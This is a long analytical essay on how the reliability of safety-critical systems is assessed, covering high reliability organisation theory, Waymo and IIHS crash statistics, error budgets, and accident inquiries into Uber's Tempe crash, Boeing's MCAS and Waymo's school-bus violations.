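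One chapter of Sagan's book is about an American bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs that caught fire and crashed near the early-warning radar station at Thule in January 1968. The bomber had been circling the station so that, if communications failed, its crew could report whether the station was still there. Sagan points out that this extra check could itself have caused a false warning. If the bomber had hit the station, or one of its bombs had produced a nuclear explosion, commanders would have lost contact with both at once, as they would have expected in a Soviet attack.

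In *Limits of safety*, a conference abstract, Sagan attributes the danger to three conditions. Extra safety devices in a complex organisation often create hidden ways for several parts to fail together. Tight coupling makes one failure spread quickly. People also protect their own interests, which limits what the organisation learns from its accidents. The last condition is a serious problem for the Berkeley theory, because an organisation cannot learn from small failures that its members conceal.

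Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. But Leveson and colleagues observe that a near-accident is ambiguous, because it can show either that people were lucky or that their defences worked well. To decide which, one has to know what prevented the accident. In some of Sagan's cases, it was an individual's common sense rather than a safeguard working as planned. The Berkeley researchers could reasonably count such cases in their favour, since they admired organisations that leave room for individual judgement.

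The absence of an accidental nuclear explosion does not prove that the weapons are safe either. If the rate of such explosions is constant, 60 years without one show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that they happen less than once every 20 years on average. The true rate could still be one every 25 years, which few people would call safe.

La Porte and Rochlin objected that Sagan had created a false opposition. They had asked how some organisations work so well from day to day, and had not claimed that any could avoid accidents for ever. Rochlin and colleagues had written in 1987 that the idea of normal accidents seemed well grounded in experience and theory. On this reading, good practices may greatly lower the accident rate even if Perrow is right that it will never reach zero.

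### Choosing organisations that had succeeded

The field studies are weaker evidence about whether the practices lower the failure rate. Suppose that nine in ten organisations in a dangerous industry use double checks, and that the checks make no difference. Researchers who visit only the safest organisations will find double checks at nine in ten of them and may conclude that the checks work. They would have to visit the least safe organisations to discover that double checks are just as common there.

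Roberts concedes that most research on high reliability still chooses its organisations in this way. She also admits that her group knew little about the organisations' history, so some of the practices it saw may no longer have served a purpose. She illustrates this with a story, probably invented, about an artillery crew in which one soldier always stood aside with his fist clenched. A veteran of the First World War explained that the soldier was holding the horses, which the crew no longer had.

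The carrier study includes some comparisons over time. Rochlin and colleagues observed a new carrier whose crew had a great deal to learn before serious flying could begin. They also followed a ship that had lost two weeks of training to save money, and thought the risks to its crew were visibly higher. These comparisons suggest that practice at sea matters, although the researchers judged the risk by eye. They provide much less evidence on whether double checks or a flexible hierarchy matter.

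Researchers also disagree about which organisations count as highly reliable. Future Media Training's *Professor Andrew Hopkins' Working Papers* lists a 2007 paper in which Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, criticised the original definition and later attempts to replace it. Rochlin had proposed six criteria in 1993. Among other things, the organisation must keep performing well to be allowed to continue, cannot easily trade safety for output, and faces events that it can describe in advance only in general terms. These criteria avoid selecting organisations by their records, but they describe only the demands on an organisation, not how well it meets them.

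Without a measure of reliability, people may withdraw the label "high reliability organisation" after an accident, which protects the theory from contrary evidence. In 2001 the American submarine Greeneville sank a Japanese ship after two crew members failed to question their captain's actions. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (2003) printed an article saying that the submarine had gone from a high reliability organisation to a low reliability one in a matter of hours. That may be true, but a label that can change so quickly is of little help to someone deciding whether to trust an organisation. The Enterprise itself had run aground off San Diego shortly before the 1987 carrier study appeared.

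The original organisations also had unusual advantages that may explain some of their success. La Porte and a colleague wrote in 1991 that members of such organisations had "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations" and used fairly stable technology. Leveson and colleagues reply that most high-risk organisations have neither advantage. This limits what the studies can show about open-ended domains, since even the surprises that carrier crews meet arise while they are using machines they understand very well.

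These organisations could also put safety first more easily. Preventing collisions is the main purpose of air traffic control, and an aircraft carrier in peacetime can cancel flights in bad weather. A company with customers and deadlines has more to lose by stopping. Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA gave its shuttle staff screensavers that counted down the seconds to a deadline for completing the International Space Station. Air traffic control, one of the original cases, may now fit the theory less well. *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World* reports a gap between the theory and practice there.

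### Reliable but unsafe

Leveson and colleagues also object that both schools confuse reliability with safety. They define reliability narrowly, as meeting specified requirements, and safety as freedom from unacceptable losses. By these definitions, a chemical plant that delivers its products on time while poisoning its neighbours is reliable but unsafe, and a plant that is never built is safe but produces nothing.

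Accidents can happen even if every component is reliable in this sense. When the Mars Polar Lander lowered its legs during descent, the movement produced brief signals, which the engineers knew about and considered normal. The software, following its requirements, treated the signals as evidence of a landing and shut down the engines. The spacecraft crashed even though its legs, engines and software had all met their specifications.

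Organisations can fail in the same way. In 1987 a ferry capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge. Different people had made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable. Each decision may have been sensible from their point of view, but nobody saw how the decisions would interact. An organisation that encourages everyone to do their own job dependably may not discover such a problem.

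The objection depends partly on how failure is defined. If failure includes more than departures from the specification, the Mars Polar Lander's crash counts against its reliability. But a broader definition does not remove the conflict between goals. An aircraft carrier could reduce accidents by letting only its best pilots land, in perfect weather, but its other pilots would then have no training for war. Someone who reads that an organisation is "highly reliable" should therefore ask what it does reliably, and who is worse off as a result.

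### How institutions assess organisations now

Regulators, insurers and hospital boards cannot spend months observing every organisation they have to judge, so they rely on quicker methods, each of which can miss something the field studies found important.

Auditors compare an organisation's work with its written procedures, for example by checking whether nurses sign for each dose of a dangerous drug. Like checking a program against its specification, this misses whatever the document leaves out. On the aircraft carriers, much of the knowledge that kept people safe was not in the procedures.

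Safety culture surveys are meant to cover some of what audits leave out. A hospital may ask its staff whether they feel free to question a senior doctor, or whether managers blame people who report mistakes, and publish the share of favourable answers. The survey measures only what staff say about these habits. Nurses in a careful hospital may notice more problems than nurses in a careless one, and so give their hospital a lower score.

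Near-miss reports supply some of the information that the Navy did not record about corrected mistakes. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since the 1970s, so that pilots and controllers can describe dangerous events with less fear of punishment. The reports are useful for finding hazards, but their number is a poor measure of safety. A hospital with 2,000 near misses a year whose staff report a tenth of them would record 200, while a hospital with 1,000 whose staff report half would record 500.

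Peer inspectors can judge more than the paperwork because they do similar work themselves. The World Association of Nuclear Operators, which power companies founded after the Chernobyl disaster, sends experienced staff from other plants to watch operators and question managers. A visiting operator may recognise bad habits that no procedure mentions. But she may also overlook the same problems as her hosts, and the whole industry has an interest in appearing safe.

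Researchers would have to compare scores with later injuries or deaths to find out whether any of these assessments predict harm, as they have done with doctors' examinations. Scores collected after an accident are weaker evidence, because the accident may have changed the answers. Researchers would also need many hospitals. Suppose two hospitals each treat 10,000 patients a year, and the one with a good score seriously harms eight of them on average while the one with a poor score harms ten. The better hospital will record at least as many harmed patients as the worse one in more than a third of years.

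Experience in health care gives some reason for caution about the programmes that these scores are meant to support. Hospitals have worked hard to reduce preventable harm since 1999, when the American report *To Err is Human* drew attention to the problem. According to *Safety III*, a paper that argues for a systems approach, progress has been relatively limited outside a few areas. Myers and Sutcliffe (2022), in *High reliability organising in healthcare*, judged that there was "still a long way left to go", although Sutcliffe had helped to develop the theory. The slow progress could mean that the practices do not work in hospitals, or that hospitals have not really adopted them. Neither explanation establishes whether hospitals with better scores are safer than others.

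Nuclear plants, like airline pilots, have too few serious accidents to check their scores against. Inspectors can instead use more common events, such as unplanned shutdowns, but these may have different causes from disasters. A plant could greatly reduce its equipment failures and remain just as exposed to an accident like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, in which no equipment failed.

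## Records of operation: driverless cars and online services

Driverless taxis have minor collisions every day, so assessors can count their failures directly, which inspectors of nuclear plants cannot do. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, reported 797 crashes to the US government in six months, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Many such collisions are trivial. In 41 per cent of those Waymo has analysed, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile per hour. To measure reliability from these reports, assessors have to decide which crashes count, divide their number by the distance driven and choose a fair standard of comparison.

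### Three crashes instead of 58

Waymo publishes the distance its cars cover without a human driver, along with a list of their crashes. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles this way in five urban areas. Waymo estimates that, compared with human drivers covering the same distance in the same places, its cars had 95 per cent fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone (55 fewer), 82 per cent fewer in which an airbag inflated (357 fewer) and 82 per cent fewer in which anyone was hurt (841 fewer). The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault.

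The 95 per cent figure rests on very few crashes. If 55 fewer crashes is a reduction of about 95 per cent, human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance and Waymo's cars had about three. Chance has a large effect on a count that small. With 95 per cent confidence, the true average for that distance is between 0.6 and 8.8 crashes, or between one in 440 million miles and one in 31 million. Human drivers have about one in 4.7 million. Waymo's cars therefore seem to have between 85 and 99 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, which would make them between about seven and 90 times as safe. Even the low end of that range is a large improvement, but three crashes are too few to give a more precise estimate.

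The city figures are weaker still. Waymo's published rates and percentages imply roughly these numbers of serious crashes:

| Area | Million miles | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Chance that a fleet at the human rate would do as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 33 | 2 | Under 0.1% |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 10 | 1 | Under 0.1% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0 | Under 0.1% |
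| Austin | 21.1 | 4 | 0 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 2 | 0 | 15% |

Waymo's page gives a reduction of 100 per cent for Atlanta, where about two crashes were expected and none happened. A fleet no safer than human drivers would also have none about one time in seven.

The headline percentage rose from 92 per cent in March 2026, after 170 million miles (Waymo, 2026), to 94 per cent in June, after 220 million (Waymo, 2026). These figures fit a count that stayed at three while the number expected of human drivers grew. The rise doesn't show that the cars improved, because a fleet with a constant rate of one serious crash in 90 million miles would have about a one in three chance of driving another 100 million without one.

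The count may also change, because Waymo relies on police reports to decide whether an injury was serious and marks a case "unknown" if it has not obtained the report in time. If three such cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95 to 90 per cent.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The 58 expected crashes are an estimate, and how Waymo calculates it matters as much as the count of Waymo's own crashes. Waymo uses police records from the counties where it operates. It counts crashes involving passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use, excluding freeways, and divides that count by the miles people drive on those roads.

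The benchmark for human drivers counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a crash between two human drivers involves both of them. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo's rate counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so comparing it with 1.9 would make the taxis look much worse than they are.

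People often don't report crashes to the police, but Waymo must report its crashes to the federal government. A government study estimated that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the human injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. It doesn't correct the human rates for serious-injury crashes or crashes that set off an airbag, because nobody has a good estimate of how many of those go unreported. The comparisons for those crashes therefore probably favour human drivers slightly.

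The last adjustment is for where the driving takes place. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If they do a fifth of their driving downtown, their average is 2.8. A taxi fleet that does four-fifths of its driving downtown should be compared with people who do the same, whose average would be 5.2. Waymo makes this calculation for many small areas of each city. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the figures for human mileage are annual averages.

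### An independent count

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made their own comparison using a different method. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) began with 1,692 federal crash reports from all driverless-car companies between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then excluded those in which a person was driving, those away from public roads and those that were hardly crashes, such as a parking gate touching a car.

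They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, which had driven about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas would have had about 203 police-reported crashes over that distance, so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower (95 per cent confidence interval: 60 to 75 per cent). Its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower.

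Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* objected that the study compared a few dozen Waymo crashes with more than 24 million by human drivers nationwide. This imbalance is not a problem, because the large human sample makes the human rate very precise and almost all the uncertainty comes from the smaller count. If 203 crashes were expected, chance alone would almost never produce as few as 64.

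The subjective reading of crash descriptions is a stronger reason for doubt. The researchers partly checked their judgments against signs of police involvement in the reports. They found such signs in 68 per cent of the crashes they had judged reportable, 42 per cent of the "maybes" and 16 per cent of the rest, which suggests that their judgments were reasonable and perhaps slightly biased against the cars.

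In San Francisco, the size of Waymo's advantage over human drivers depends heavily on the benchmark. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes there at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo's page gives 6.71. Correcting for unreported crashes would close only part of the gap, raising 1.27 to about 1.87. Much of the rest probably comes from location, since the IIHS figure covers the whole urbanised area and Waymo's gives most weight to the streets where its taxis are busiest. Waymo's own rate is 0.67, which is 90 per cent below its own benchmark but only 64 per cent below the corrected IIHS figure. This comparison is rough because the periods and definitions differ. Waymo's adjustment for location is sensible in principle, and its cars do better on either benchmark, but the direction of the difference is more reliable than its exact size.

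Waymo's researchers had earlier published two peer-reviewed comparisons. As *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises them, the study of the first 7.1 million miles found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes and 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes. The study of 56.7 million miles divided crashes into 11 types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at junctions.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types, which needs no mileage data and so can cover every company that files reports. If junction collisions fall from 40 in every 100 crashes to 12, the cars have either improved more at junctions than elsewhere or got worse everywhere else. The mix alone can't show which, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix. But the paper's results are in the same direction as Waymo's.

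### Insurance claims

Insurance claims provide a separate record of crashes. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with a human baseline drawn from more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. According to the counts quoted by Human Progress, Waymo's cars had nine claims for property damage, where human drivers would have had 78, and two for bodily injury, where human drivers would have had 26. These are reductions of 88 and 92 per cent.

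A liability claim indicates that someone held the car's operator responsible, whereas the crash counts include cases in which another driver hit a stationary taxi. Waymo (2024) called the study robust evidence that it was not responsible for the vast majority of its collisions. However, both injury claims were still open at the time, and two claims are an even smaller sample than the three crashes. The same calculation as before gives a reduction in injury claims of 72 to 99 per cent.

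Not all insurers are ready to rely on such numbers. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that the insurers' association NAMIC wants credible data on the frequency, size and causes of claims and on repair costs before its members price automated miles differently. Eleven claims against one company would give an insurer little evidence for setting prices.

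### Who collected the data

Waymo has a stake in these results. It publishes the main record, its researchers wrote the peer-reviewed studies, and Engadget's *Waymo's driverless cars are apparently an insurance company's dream* describes the Swiss Re study as an unpaid partnership between the two companies. Waymo responds that federal law requires it to report the crashes, that it publishes an identifier for each one, and that anyone can repeat its calculations.

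The IIHS study partly confirms this answer. Its researchers reached a similar conclusion from the federal reports, though they still had to take the mileage from Waymo. A false mileage could account for the whole difference only if the true distance were less than a third of what Waymo claims.

Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, and no national rule requires them to, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. A company with a poor record also has less reason to volunteer its rate. Waymo's results are therefore weak evidence about driverless cars in general. IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that current data collection was not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

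### The average driver as a standard

The average crash rate for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues write that a lower crash rate than this does not by itself make a fleet "safe". Their benchmark reflects how people actually drive, so a different one would be needed to show how well a person could drive. Waymo uses a model of an ideal driver, who is sober and watching the danger, in its own testing. Waymo cannot calculate a crash rate for such a driver, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

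Some critics quoted by Infobae add that the human fleet includes many old cars, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking, but the figures don't support this. By Waymo's account, emergency braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of all crashes, so it would prevent about one crash in eight. The Swiss Re study also separately compared Waymo's cars with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo reports that its cars still had 86 per cent fewer property claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims.

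GHSA, the association of state road-safety officials, has defended the human benchmark on principle, writing in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that "progress, not perfection, must be the standard" for driverless cars, as it was for seat belts and airbags. This argument for judging by reliability instead of correctness is persuasive about total harm, but it leaves open who should bear the harm that remains. Even if driverless cars save many more people than they hurt, they may hit a pedestrian whom a human driver would have avoided.

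According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, objects to the use of totals because he thinks they can serve as public relations, drawing attention away from unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. Crash counts miss failures that don't end in a crash. In May 2026, Waymo stopped carrying passengers on freeways to correct how its cars handled construction sites. Yet federal records contained no Waymo crash in Phoenix connected with freeway construction, according to *Data*, a news report on the company's cars in that city.

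About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crash sample were empty, which also lowers the injury rate because there was nobody inside to hurt. Of the crashes with an empty car, 81 per cent damaged only property, compared with 55 per cent of those with passengers. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed, which do not depend on whether anyone is inside, fell by a similar amount. The second point is convincing, so empty cars may explain some of the reduction in injuries but not most of it.

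### Remote helpers and new software

Waymo's cars can request help from staff at a remote centre in confusing situations. Critics question whether the cars are really autonomous. Waymo replies that its staff supply information while the car does the driving, and that an outside auditor has approved the arrangement. The crash rate measures the whole service, including the software, the sensors, the maintenance workers and the remote staff, and this matters more for assessing reliability than whether the cars count as autonomous. If Waymo doubled the number of cars each remote worker looks after, the old record would be weaker evidence about the changed service.

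Software changes cause the same difficulty. Waymo pools the miles driven by every software version since it began. It argues that separate figures would each contain too few crashes, that car safety researchers often pool different systems, and that recent versions drove most of the miles. These are good reasons for pooling when assessing what the service has achieved so far, but weaker ones when assessing whether the latest update is safe.

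Serious crashes are too rare to show quickly whether a software update has made Waymo's cars less safe. The fleet drives about four million miles a week and has had one serious crash in about 90 million miles, so one would be expected about every five months. Waymo may well have replaced the software by then. Crashes with any injury are more useful, since the fleet has about 2.7 a week. If an update doubled that rate, Waymo would probably notice within a month or so. But an update could make rare, severe crashes more likely without affecting less serious ones.

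### Deaths

Waymo does not report a separate rate for fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too low. The fleet has now driven nearly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a fleet with no deaths, but its record includes at least one death. In September 2025, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and was killed by another car.

Waymo's record is now long enough to detect a very large reduction in fatal crashes, but not a moderate one. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about six per 271 million miles, the distance in Waymo's record. If Waymo's cars were twice as safe and had three fatal crashes, the result would be suggestive at best, because drivers at the human rate would have three or fewer about 15 per cent of the time.

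Waymo has tried to fill the gap with simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced a driver who had been responding to someone else. This is some evidence that the cars would avoid the mistakes that kill people now. The simulations do not cover deaths that only a driverless car would cause, because the researchers started with crashes involving human drivers.

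### Records that do not separate kinds of failure

A total count of failures can mislead even an assessor who uses it cautiously. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor inside a driverless car that repeatedly either lets the car continue or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. A detailed log records which kind of failure occurred, while a coarse one records only that the monitor failed.

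If the monitor has never failed, the difference has no effect. Salako and Muhammad then suppose that it fails once after a long run of correct decisions, and use conservative Bayesian inference to work out how many more an assessor needs to see before she is again 95 per cent confident in it.

A simplified case shows why the kind of failure matters. Suppose the assessor is 90 per cent sure that the monitor is good, meaning that it fails no more than once in 10,000 decisions. She has no evidence about how a good monitor's failures divide between false alarms and missed dangers. Then the monitor misses a danger. Good monitors might fail only through false alarms, and if so, this one is not good. The lowest confidence she can justify in the monitor therefore falls to zero, and no later run of successes can raise it.

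With the coarse log, she would see one failure of unknown kind, which a good monitor could easily have produced, and conclude that some more failure-free operation would be enough to restore her confidence. She would have applied a cautious method correctly, but the full record would not support her conclusion, because the method can account only for the data in the log, which omits the kind of failure.

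Confidence is lost permanently only if the assessor considers it possible that a good monitor never misses a danger. An assessor can often rule this out, for example by citing tests in which even the best detectors sometimes missed pedestrians. Salako and Muhammad therefore repeat the calculation with a minimum probability of one in 10¹⁵ for each kind of failure. Confidence can then recover, but slowly. After about 900 billion failure-free decisions followed by one failure, the assessor with the detailed log needs about ten trillion more correct decisions, roughly 1,000 times as many as the assessor with the coarse log.

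They also offer a method for logs that count failures without recording their kind. If the log shows two failures, an assessor can calculate her confidence for two false alarms, two missed dangers and one of each, then use the lowest result. Their targets are illustrative, and they have not linked the monitor's decisions to crashes per mile, so the exact numbers don't apply to any real car. The calculation also assumes that someone can tell which decisions were wrong. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or been unnecessary, and engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

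The same problem can arise with crash totals. In the IIHS study, Waymo's overall crash rate was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers, but its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19 per cent higher. There were only three such crashes, so the true rate could have been anywhere from about 60 per cent lower to nearly four times as high. Waymo's later record has nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with the 65 that Waymo would expect from human drivers. These figures largely remove the worry about cyclists, but they are available only because Waymo reports those crashes separately.

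### Error budgets

Online services build up records much faster than driverless cars do. A busy website handles more requests in a day than a fleet of them makes trips in a year, and its servers log most failures automatically. Its engineers can therefore manage reliability from week to week, using a method that Google made popular.

Operators of online services first choose a target below 100 per cent, such as 99.9 per cent availability. A perfect service would be extremely expensive, and users would hardly notice the difference. If a customer's home connection works 99 per cent of the time, raising the service's availability from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent raises the availability she experiences only from about 98.9 to 99.0 per cent.

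The error budget is the amount of failure that the target allows. A month of 30 days has 43,200 minutes, so a target of 99.9 per cent allows about 43 minutes of failure. If a faulty update takes the service down for half an hour, the engineers have 13 minutes left for the rest of the month. If they use those up too, they stop releasing new features and work on reliability until the service is back within its target, though they still release urgent repairs.

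Halting changes helps because updates are a common cause of outages. The rule also settles in advance a common disagreement between developers, who want to release new features, and the people who keep the service running, who want to leave it alone. Developers may take risks as long as some of the budget remains. Engineers can also track how fast failures are using up the budget. If one request in 100 starts to fail, ten times the allowed share, a month's budget will last three days, and they can withdraw the latest update well before then.

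Because availability does not measure whether answers were right, a chatbot's owner could set a second budget for wrong answers. People would have to grade the answers, and they can grade only a sample. Suppose the target is 98 per cent right and graders check 500 answers a week, which allows ten mistakes. A chatbot exactly on target would exceed that limit by chance in about 40 per cent of weeks. The owner would need larger samples or longer periods before halting changes on that evidence.

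Error budgets are also suited only to small failures that people can recover from. A customer who sees an error message, for example, can try again. A driverless taxi company could not set a budget for injured pedestrians, but it could sensibly set one for late pick-ups or for cars that stop and block a lane.

### What the first passengers could know

An operating record includes things that testers don't have to think of, such as how other people behave around the system. Waymo's record shows 15 injury collisions at junctions, 96 per cent fewer than the expected 404. But it shows 88 rear-end collisions with injuries, just 48 per cent fewer than the expected 169, and these make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars were usually the ones in front. To predict this from a simulation, engineers would need a good model of how people drive behind robot taxis,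 which they could hardly have built before robot taxis were on the road.

Passengers who judge a driverless service by its record are relying on trips in which earlier passengers took the risk. When Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, its cars covered 74,000 driverless miles there that year. In the second half of 2021 they had one crash that IIHS researchers thought a person might have reported, a rate of 3.05 per million miles, compared with 4.42 for human drivers. One crash is compatible with any true rate from 0.08 to 17 per million miles, so the cars could have been far safer than human drivers or several times as dangerous.

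By the rule of three, Waymo's cars would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that such crashes were rarer than in the company's overall human benchmark. They did not reach 14 million driverless miles until 2024. Passengers in the first four years had to rely on the company's tests and its judgement of those tests, as the first passengers in a new city still do.

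## Accident reports and inquiries: failures that nobody had specified

A record of crashes shows how often a system fails but seldom why. Suppose a fleet of driverless cars has had three serious crashes. If the crashes had nothing in common, the owner can do little except keep counting them, but if the software mistook a low sun for a traffic light each time, one repair may prevent the next crash. Investigators look for causes of this kind by reconstructing a single failure in detail and trying to find which assumption was false, as the assumption about radar echoes was at Thule.

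In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents. It told the Senate in 2019 that it is not a regulator and works by making safety recommendations. It does not assign blame, and the law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. These restrictions probably help investigators, because companies have less to fear from answering their questions frankly.

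### Leveson's claim about requirements

Nancy Leveson, whose experiment with 27 versions of one program was described earlier, wrote that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements", in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight. In a talk summarised by Castor (2020), she contrasted unsafe requirements with errors in design or implementation. If she is right, proving that programs meet their specifications would prevent very few of these accidents.

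Several lost spacecraft support Leveson's argument, and Colyer (2017) summarises her study of them in *The role of software in spacecraft accidents*. The Ariane 5 rocket exploded in 1996 because of specification and design errors in software reused from Ariane 4. The software relied on a limit on horizontal speed that held for Ariane 4's flight path but not for Ariane 5's. The requirements for the Mars Polar Lander did not mention the false signals from its legs.

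The Mars Climate Orbiter fits her claim less well. NASA lost it because software for calculating its path used imperial units. The specification for the data called for metric units, so the requirement was sound and the program violated it.

The figures that Ladkin cited also support Leveson, since few of the failures involved software that violated its specification. But a high share of requirements errors may partly reflect how well engineers check their code. Suppose a program starts with 90 coding faults and ten requirements faults, and checks against the requirements remove 99 per cent of the coding faults but none of the requirements faults. On average, 0.9 coding faults and all ten requirements faults remain, so requirements faults now make up 92 per cent of the total. If a manager decided from this share that checking code was a waste of money and stopped doing it, coding faults would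 soon cause many more accidents.

Leveson found that in several spacecraft accident reports, investigators implicated the software but never examined how engineers had developed it, so anyone who classifies those accidents has to guess at part of the cause. After any accident, somebody can also write a requirement that would have ruled it out, which makes it tempting to blame the requirements every time. Her claim is a good rough guide to carefully tested systems, but the evidence doesn't support a phrase as strong as "virtually all".

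### A pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The official NTSB report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a more complicated account than KPBS (2019), which reported that the car did not recognise her as a jaywalking pedestrian.

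The car was inside its operational design domain. Uber allowed tests at night, on mapped urban roads, at up to 45 miles per hour, and the road was dry and lit. The car's system reported no faults on the trip.

The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and at first classified her as a vehicle. It predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was to continue along the lane. Objects of unknown type had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crossing had no explicit goal either, but the software could still predict that they would cross if it kept classifying them as pedestrians and measuring their speed.

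Uber's automated driving system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it also discarded her earlier positions, which were evidence that she was crossing the road. It first detected her when she was about 110 metres away, and the car could have stopped in roughly 40 metres even within Uber's limits on automatic braking.

Uber had also designed the software to wait one second before braking hard in an emergency, because its engineers worried about false alarms. The software did not alert the operator during that second. If the car could no longer avoid a collision after the delay, it would sound an alert and slow down gently, although braking harder would have reduced the force of the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

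Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to handle emergencies. She was looking down towards her phone until about one second before the impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works.

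Uber's engineers had also disabled Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while the test system was driving. Fortune (2019) reports that, less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car to one.

The software's treatment of pedestrians was a serious weakness, but Uber expected experimental software to have weaknesses. Uber's most dangerous assumption was that a person with almost nothing to do would keep watching the road. A crash rate could not have revealed this assumption, and it would have given Uber no reason to make the repairs it later made, such as keeping an object's earlier positions when its classification changes.

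### What Boeing expected of pilots

Boeing also relied on people to deal with a software malfunction. Its 737 MAX airliner had a system called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. On two flights, false readings from a sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly. A Lion Air flight crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Ejere in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

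*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (NTSB, 2019) examines how Boeing assessed the danger of an unintended activation of MCAS. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the activation and respond correctly. The NTSB found that the pilots on the two flights did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

The sensor fault had set off several other warnings at the same time. According to Aerospace America, the NTSB concluded that multiple alerts can add to pilots' workload, and this combination did not prompt the crews to carry out the right procedure immediately. Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to all the alerts together. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, allowed manufacturers to make assumptions about pilots without clearly explaining how to account for multiple alerts.

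Such an assumption can account for most of a calculated safety level. Suppose a sensor fault sets off the system on one flight in 100,000, and engineers assume that one crew in 10,000 will fail to cope. The calculated risk is one crash in a billion flights. If half of all crews fail to cope, the true risk is one crash in 200,000 flights, which is 5,000 times as high. This is so even though the engineers were right about the sensor and the software does what they specified.

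The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, including that manufacturers consider how all possible alerts would affect pilots. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would". But he stressed that the report did not analyse the actions of the accident pilots, according to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*. The report therefore shows that the assumption was unsafe, but does not fully explain why these crews responded as they did.

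### Stopped school buses

Waymo's trouble with school buses differs from the other cases because a written rule covered it. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, but Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses. According to The Robot Report, Austin's school district listed 19 incidents since the start of the school year in a letter, including one in which a car passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it.

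| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October 2025 | The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, opens an investigation after a case in Georgia |
| By 17 November 2025 | Waymo updates the software in all the affected cars |
| 1 December 2025 | Austin's school district records another violation |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo notifies NHTSA of a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
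| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes a bus that is loading students in Austin |
| January 2026 | The NTSB opens its own investigation |
| 3 March 2026 | The NTSB publishes preliminary findings |

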